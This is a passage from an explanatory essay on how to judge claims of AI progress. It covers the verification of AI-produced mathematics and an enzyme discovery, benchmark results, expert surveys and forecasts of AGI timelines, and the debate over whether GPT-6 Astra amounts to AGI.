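Dated prompts would show whether a model was given the main idea or came up with it. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph of a paper on an earlier result as human or AI-written, with links to the prompts and conversations. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* notes that such labelling takes a lot of time and that the division isn't always clear, for example when a person selects and corrects an AI's output.

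### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers produced by a model it had not released. The quasi-Riemann proof was among them. Understanding AI reports 706 significant results.

About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena, which leaves nearly 400 without any. OpenAI has since retracted three of those because of a sign error. Nobody had systematically checked the rest, so the share retracted, less than 1%, is not an error rate. The papers with code also need checking, because the code may cover only part of an argument, and by mid-November nobody had systematically run Buzzard's tests on the collection.

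The Riemann proof got that scrutiny within a day because dozens of people put aside other work to check it. They could hardly do the same for hundreds of less famous theorems. Not every paper in the collection therefore deserves the same confidence, even though a checker could in principle verify whether each complete formal proof is correct.

### An enzyme system in Copenhagen

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Biology has no equivalent of Lean, the software used to check mathematical proofs, so only laboratory work can confirm what a new enzyme does.

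The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the enzyme system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The system could be real and new to science even if Claude contributed little. If the group's findings were in Claude's context, Claude may have found a pattern the researchers had missed, or may have restated what they already suspected.

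To tell these apart, researchers could give the same model only what was public before the group's work began and check whether it reaches the same conclusion. They would also need to count its wrong suggestions. A model that proposes 200 possible enzyme systems, one of which exists, may be useful to a laboratory that can test them all, but it has shown much less insight than a model that proposes only the right one.

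### Tests that count the failures

A benchmark avoids this difficulty by choosing its problems in advance. Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, consists of research-level problems whose writers already know the answers. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of them (97.6%). It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

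FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 open math problems. On a fixed budget, Astra solved two of them, or 3%. With so few problems, its true rate on similar ones could be from under 1% to about 10%. Across all attempts, it reportedly solved five, at a computing cost of more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solution.

The same model can score 98% on one test and 3% on the other because people have already managed to solve the problems with known answers, while some open problems need an idea nobody has had, and perhaps some can't be settled by any short argument. Open problems also get harder as a group over time, since people and AI systems solve the easier ones. A model could therefore score 3% and still have great mathematical ability, and few mathematicians would solve even two such problems in a short time. But anyone who gives Astra an open problem should expect it to fail.

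An AI with a low success rate can still make many discoveries if it attempts enough problems. At a rate of 2 in 68, a company would have to try about 24,500 open problems to get 722 results, which is feasible for an AI but not for people. OpenAI's unreleased model may have had a much higher success rate than Astra, or easier problems. The number of papers alone doesn't show whether the model solved most of the problems it attempted or only a small fraction of a very large number.

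## Expert surveys and forecasts of general AI

Expert forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by several decades, and some experts think it is already here. The disagreement is partly due to differences in survey questions and respondents.

### What the surveys asked and found

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It isn't only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% responded. AI Impacts asked them when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning that machines can do every task better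 and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer was 2042.

These researchers answered before the release of nearly all the models discussed so far. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals AI Impacts sampled.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has a panel of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and others. It also surveys superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. Here AGI means a commercially available system that:

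- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour

(A footnote in the same report gives a different definition, based on top human performance.)

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. News reports often give only the year, which makes AGI sound closer than the experts think. Treating the experts' median answers as a single forecast gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%), rising to 50% only around 2057.

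The institute's definition leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person, so it should be easier to meet than AI Impacts' definition. Yet the panel gave a later date. The difference must come from something else, such as who answered or how the question was asked.

A third survey asked about methods instead of dates. In a report published in March 2025, the AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. Of the respondents, 76% thought this unlikely or very unlikely. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the survey had 475 respondents, 67% from universities and 19% from companies. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, but the question covered all current approaches. The result is also hard to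 apply to later systems, because people can disagree about whether a new training method scales up an old approach or is a different one.

The newest survey gives the earliest dates for AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) ("Researchers warn about the greatest risk of AI") reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for.

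| When will AGI arrive? | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| Never | 3.9% |

The median answer is therefore three to five years, or about 2029 to 2031. But 52.4% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. At least 19 of the 103 respondents must have said both that a breakthrough is needed and that AGI is here or no more than five years away, so some people who doubt current methods still don't expect a long wait. With so few respondents, the true share who think AGI exists could easily be anywhere from 15% to 31%, even if the sample was random. It may not have been, since this was a small online survey.

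### How wording changes the date

AI Impacts also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about what is technically possible, whether or not companies adopt the machines.

| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 100 years away |
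| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the latest survey, the forecast date for machines doing every occupation is 56 years after the date for every task. This makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task by 2042, they can do every occupation by then. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. A plausible reason is that people asked about whole occupations remember the difficult parts, while people asked about "every task" think of a list of separate skills. Different respondents get the two questions, so nobody has to reconcile the answers.

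The same survey of researchers produced forecast dates of 2042 and 2098, so people can quote it to argue either that researchers expect AGI soon or that they don't.

A smaller change of wording also affects forecasts. A survey can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens by a given year, such as 2040. AI Impacts (2017) found that people consistently gave later forecasts when asked the second way. It doesn't know which way is more reliable, and it used both in its 2023 survey.

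The date also depends on how the analysts combine the answers. Suppose three experts give 2030, 2040 and 2140. The median is 2040, but the mean is 2070. In the actual surveys, each respondent gives three combinations of year and probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* reports that his reanalysis gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A range like this is more informative than a single year. For example, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 2047 from the 2023 survey, but also a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

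### Forecasters who keep updating

In early 2026, users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make and revise forecasts, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). In 2020, their median forecast was about 50 years away. TechBullion misstates the result of AI Impacts' 2023 survey by seven years, so its other figures may also be unreliable. Metaculus users have a reputation for accuracy to protect, and most have no product to sell, but few have seen unreleased models.

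The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. Its main forecast is for an "automated coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system could still be poor at medicine or teaching. When Kokotajlo gives an earlier year than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, they may be forecasting different things rather than disagreeing.

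The scenario gave 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous coding. By January 2026, the group behind it had moved its dates later, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, told the newspaper that many others had done the same after seeing how uneven AI's performance was. In April, Kokotajlo's date was 2028, and in August the project's forecasts became slightly earlier again. The original model relied heavily on METR's time horizons, so any error in them would have carried over to the forecast. The group campaigns for limits on AI development, and a near date makes its case more urgent. But it publishes its method, so others can check whether the date follows from the evidence.

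The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that it gives no definition. Benaich grades his own predictions each year and counted two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. This one can hardly be checked, because without a definition he would first have to decide what he had predicted.

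### Dates from company leaders

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, and in October he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that it could be 2028 or 2029. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports these estimates and attributes part of the change to progress with agents. In April, Hassabis still listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems.

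Other leaders have given earlier dates. TechBullion reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that AGI could arrive by 2027. It also reports that Elon Musk, who first predicted AGI for 2025, later expected it by the end of 2026. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving".

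These people know things that survey respondents don't, such as how unreleased models perform and how much computing power their companies have ordered. But they also have reasons to give early dates, which can attract investors and staff. Hassabis acknowledged using some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take the technology more seriously. This makes his date harder to use as evidence, even if his forecast is sincere.

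*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at leading companies that AI would improve itself explosively. Company researchers may know more, or people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join such companies. Some academics also have an interest in being sceptical, because they work on alternatives to language models and would benefit if current methods stopped producing progress. Interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

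*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, found that nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The panel gave a 23% chance to a rapid-progress scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight*.

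### How past forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet grade a forecast for 2050, but the same kinds of people have made many forecasts about earlier events. Several were too slow:

- In 2022, a tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI reached it in July 2025.
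- In spring 2026, the institute's panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had even closed. (Naam later put the same model at about 4 hours.)
- In 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and Alpöge announced his proof with Claude in November 2026.

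One surprise doesn't show that a forecaster is bad, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 cases. But these three surprises were all in the same direction. Earlier forecasts look more balanced. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counted six milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey that researchers had expected too early and six that they had expected too late.

Company leaders and other prominent people have more often been too optimistic about speed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and judged four of them wrong:

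- Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025

Only the prediction about the mathematics medal was correct. The site selects the "loudest" predictions, so they are not a fair sample. Altman's forecast is also vague enough that someone could argue it came true.

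Still, the forecasts in the two lists that underestimated the pace of progress concerned problems with a clear right answer or a score, which developers can train models to improve on. Most of those that overestimated it concerned whole jobs or general superiority to people. If this pattern is real and continues, AI could meet a definition of AGI based on test scores earlier than the panels expect, but take longer than company leaders say to meet one based on replacing workers.

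The dates haven't moved steadily closer, either. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a median of around 2040 to 2050 from a survey in 2012 and 2013, a range that includes AI Impacts' latest date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when researchers who had answered the 2016 survey answered again in 2019, their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. People newly contacted in 2019 said 2060. A change between two surveys can therefore depend on whether the same people answered both.

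### Can a survey show that AGI already exists?

A survey is good evidence of what informed people believe and how much they disagree, which matters for planning even if the predicted dates are unreliable. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2025) that people would prepare if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, and that AGI deserves similar attention even if company leaders are too optimistic.

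Opinions are much weaker evidence about a system that people can already test. In the Cybernews survey, 23 researchers said that AGI existed and 80 did not, although all had the same definition. They may have known different facts about current models or disagreed about how many tasks make "a wide range". The survey didn't ask them to name a system or give test results, so nobody can tell which. If the share who said AGI existed rose to 90% next year, the reason could be a better model or a looser use of the term.

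The Forecasting Research Institute asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, because a forecast needs some way to be settled. But the panel could agree too early, for instance after a striking result in mathematics, or hold out long after a system had met the definition. To find out whether a system outperforms the 90th-percentile accountant on 90% of an accountant's tasks, researchers would have to give it those tasks.

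## Judging a claim, with GPT-6 Astra as the worked case

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He expected that in a few years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, perhaps to this model. In an interview quoted by the AGI Society, he said more directly, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived".

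Neither of them gave a definition or a test. Others at OpenAI were more guarded. The company did not officially declare that it had built AGI (Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the day of Huang's post, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

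Eight questions help in judging a claim like this:

1. What exactly does it say, and by which definition?
2. Which system is it about?
3. What kind of evidence supports it?
4. Under what conditions did testers get that evidence?
5. Who checked it?
6. How did people do on the same tasks, and which people were they?
7. What did nobody test?
8. What result would have counted against the claim?

### What the two men meant by AGI

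In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI a "blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it hadn't happened that way. Bauschard reads his remarks at the launch as a historical claim, like dating the start of the smartphone era, rather than a report that Astra had passed a test. Such a claim may turn out to be right, but most of the evidence for it is not yet available.

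Both men had been more specific earlier in the year. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there" and described an AGI that would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. In March, Huang said that AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI that could create a billion-dollar company, even if the company soon failed. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang's September post didn't mention this definition.

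Some definitions of AGI are much easier to meet. Forrester, a research and advisory company, also announced that AGI had arrived, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Its first stage of AGI requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", carry out related tasks over several days and notice gaps in its knowledge, though not reliably fill them. A system could meet this definition while working in only one field, which is hardly general.

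The verdict on Astra depends on which of these definitions one uses:

| Definition | Evidence about GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Forrester's first stage | Astra probably meets it |
| Huang in March: can create a billion-dollar company | No known example |
| Brockman earlier in 2026: almost any intellectual task done on a computer | Mixed scores, some below 60% |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No test covers most paid work |
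| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult on ten components | No published score |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | Strong results on small games, little evidence on other skills |

### Which system did what

Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced its solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra helped formalise and check it. The result is evidence about OpenAI's research, but it can't support a claim about Astra's own ability to find such a proof.

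The AGI Society also compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed. It could cite only "prior GPT evidence" for two of them, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by creating something its designers can't account for.

Sceptics, too, sometimes rely on evidence from a different system. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI, and described asking GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Because he used GPT-5.6, his experience is only indirect evidence about Astra. The name "Astra" is also ambiguous now, since it covers both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

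### The evidence and who checked it

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights three benchmarks on which the model scored at or near the maximum: 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The AGI Society also lists lower scores that OpenAI reported: 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which consists of business workflows. These lower scores are more relevant to Brockman's earlier description of AGI because they come from tests of the kind of work people do on computers. They suggest that Astra did not yet meet that description, although faulty tasks could account for some of the failures.

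Astra's scores depend heavily on the test conditions. Its ARC-AGI-3 score was 62.7% in the harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models. The difference goes the other way on AutomationBench, where Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version and reports 69% for Astra instead of 41.4%. The two versions evidently differ in their tasks, scoring or setup, so neither figure is a correction of the other.

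In that version, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 67%, only two points less. On a separate test of long office projects, Astra rated about 90 Elo points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo ratings come from chess, and the usual formula converts a difference of d points into an expected share of wins:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 90-point lead means Astra's work would win about 63% of comparisons with its predecessor's. Astra's presentation got worse, and GPT-5.6 Sol still led all models on presentation.

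These are clear improvements overall, but there is no obvious boundary between AGI and earlier systems. Even a small step could cross a threshold. Because Astra's lead over other models is often modest, an argument that it crossed one would have to rest on the level it reached.

ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis ran their own tests, so their results are more trustworthy than figures only OpenAI has produced. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers and benchmark creators that Astra's record scores depended on heavy prompt optimisation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, complains in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that enthusiasts got early access to the model while sceptics did not.

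Praise from an independent tester can also sound broader than it is. OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3, a claim about this one benchmark.

Huang's opinion adds little to this evidence. He supplies the chips, and in the same post he promised OpenAI's field 400,000 more. His financial interest is a good reason to rely on the test results instead, though it doesn't make him wrong.

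### Comparisons with people and missing tests

ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline, though it covers only people who completed the level. The AGI Society lists the other scores without human scores for comparison. A score of 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, could be far above what any one person would get, while 41.4% on business workflows could be well below what an ordinary office worker would get.

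Even a definition that mentions people may not specify which people. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks in Information Age which humans this means, what the systems must be smarter at, and what tools they may use.

Several proposed tests remain largely untried on Astra. The AGI Society's survey includes Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and the Robot Student Test, in which a machine takes a university degree. Nils Nilsson's Employment Test would have machines do the jobs people are paid to do. The AGI Society concludes there is no generally accepted test for AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, doubts there will ever be a single accepted test, because "general" covers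 too much.

The absence of tests limits how confident anyone can be that Astra has the full range of human abilities, but it doesn't show that the model would fail such tests.

### What would have counted against the claim?

Neither Brockman nor Huang named a result that would have changed his mind. If Astra had scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3, either could still have cited its results in mathematics or computer use.

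By contrast, François Chollet of ARC Prize said in advance what would count as progress. In March, when the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, he said that any rapid improvement on it would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Anyone who accepted this then should count Astra's result as real progress. ARC Prize had also said beforehand that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it can't fairly be accused of changing its standard on that point.

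Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, set much broader criteria in December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage bet $20,000 to Marcus's $2,000 that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, with the loser donating to charity. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

| Who could be expected to do it | Tasks |
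|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

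Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count for the bet, though developers may adapt a system to a task with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges decides the outcome. The bet leaves out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

No AI is known to have come close to completing eight of the ten tasks. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion, quotes Marcus as writing when Astra came out that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, a short item published on a small website after Huang's post, reported Marcus as saying that Astra met one or two of his ten criteria. Both estimates come from one party to the bet, and the judges don't appear to have ruled on any task.

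Translating proofs may be the closest to success, given the long formal proofs that AI systems produced later in 2026. But the clarified rules would require success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and a few famous successes don't show that reliability. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video-game task, but small grid games cover much less than "almost any" video game.

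The bet is better at confirming AGI than at ruling it out. Only six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so reaching eight requires at least two from the hardest group, which hardly any person could do. A system that passed would have very impressive range, but one that failed could still have the breadth and competence of an ordinary adult. The four tasks in the first row would be a fairer test of ordinary adult ability, although few adults could write an obituary good enough for the New York Times, as the bet requires.

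### The case that AGI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* in early 2026, months before Astra, that current language models already had general intelligence. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of the university, their argument starts from how we judge people. We consider people generally intelligent if they do reasonably well in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, without requiring them to be perfect or able to do everything. Stephen Hawking could hardly move, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

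Chen and his co-authors then consider three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence: ordinary conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and revolutionary discovery. They think leading models had reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third because hardly any people reach it. The mathematical results of late 2026 strengthen their case, at least for the systems that produced them.

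In their 2023 Noema essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had made the related argument that an AI could be general and still make many mistakes. They compared language models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. It was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it could be programmed for almost any calculation.

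The weak point is the step from judging people to judging machines, because abilities that go together in people may not in a model. Chen and his co-authors could reply that a person with severe amnesia may still be generally intelligent, so a machine doesn't need every normal ability either. This reply is good for any single missing ability but less convincing if several are missing.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus object that AGI originally meant robust competence in new situations, which success on well-known tasks doesn't establish. This is their best point. They also argue that language models only approximate intelligence statistically, but that is a claim about how the models work rather than what they can do.

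*Turing cycles* (2026) makes the simpler criticism that Chen and his co-authors slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Someone could agree that a model has some general intelligence and still deny that it has everything people now expect of an AGI.

### The case that important abilities are missing

Walsh told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". With so many possible tasks, somebody will almost certainly find one, but a single odd failure may not matter much. The criticism is stronger when the critic names in advance an ability that nearly everyone has and that a lot of other work depends on.

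*OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, which Marcus wrote before the release, gives a reason to expect such gaps. He calls it a fallacy to infer that a system is good at everything because it is brilliant at mathematics. Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a program can check the answers and developers can generate endless practice problems. Nobody can check a military strategy this way. His prediction fits METR's finding that models were much better at software tasks than at designing useful tests or judging philosophical arguments.

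He calls Astra a genuine advance and was pleased that it wrote down explicit models of the games it played, an approach he had recommended for years. He thinks the main unknown is how robust this ability is outside such games.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first point is a weak objection to calling Astra AGI, because an AGI doesn't have to outperform an expert. It matters more how much Goertzel can do that Astra can't.

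Learning from experience is the best-documented candidate for a missing ability. Brockman told Stratechery that whether memory is in the weights or in notes is a detail, so long as the system learns from its user and adapts, and that notes had worked far better than anyone had reason to expect. He is right that the method shouldn't matter for a claim about results, but by his own standard the system still has to learn. In the 2026 experiments, agents with notes improved only modestly and sometimes got worse, though the experiments didn't include Astra.

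### The case that the threshold doesn't matter

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would not try to settle the question. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, written in 2025 about OpenAI's earlier model o3, they contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion was unmistakable and changed the world at once. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither obvious nor immediately transformative, so in their view a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

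They find a flaw in each of three kinds of definition:

- A definition based on economic impact describes the world as well as the system. An AI can't replace a medical researcher if society won't let it run experiments on patients, however capable it is.
- A definition based on how the system works inside is very hard to test.
- A definition based on benchmarks encourages developers to improve the scores without making the system more useful.

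They also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which depends on what people allow it to do, such as spending money or acting without approval. Regulators can limit a system's power without deciding whether its capability amounts to AGI.

Interest rates are consistent with their view that the effects will come slowly. Halperin told Fortune that each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, by about one point. If investors believed company leaders who talk of 10% growth, real rates would be near 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on AI, but Astra's release barely moved them. This is evidence only of what investors expect, since they could think that a model is as capable as a person and still expect companies to take decades to make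 full use of it.

The prediction of slow change is the least certain part of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor base it on electricity, computers and the internet, none of which could help with its own adoption. They accept that AI might speed up its own development without limit, and they want early warning of that. But they point out that definitions of AGI don't measure this ability, so a separate test for it would be more useful than deciding whether a system is AGI.

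### Disagreements about facts and about the word

One way to tell whether people disagree about what Astra can do or about what a term like "AGI" means is to imagine that they have all seen its results on every possible test. Any disagreement that remained would be about the term.

| Question | Fact or word? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is Astra as good at work no program can check as it is at mathematics? | Fact | Blind comparisons with people's work |
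| Can it keep getting better at one job for months? | Fact | Comparing copies with and without their experience |
| Does failing at something most children can do rule out AGI? | Word | Choosing a definition |
| Must an AGI match an average adult or a leading expert? | Word | Choosing a definition |
| Will such systems transform the economy within a few years? | Fact | Data on adoption and growth |

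Huang and Marcus disagree less about facts than their statements suggest. Huang thinks that agents could create a short-lived billion-dollar app but have no chance of building Nvidia, and Marcus would probably agree with the second part. Chen and his co-authors use a less demanding definition of AGI than Marcus does, and they are more confident that success on tests reflects a general ability.

The word can still have practical consequences in contracts. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to let OpenAI's board declare that the company had achieved AGI and then withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology. According to natlikethat's personal blog post *Why there is no AGI*, the companies replaced that clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. If they had kept it, a lot of money could have depended on whether the board agreed with Brockman.
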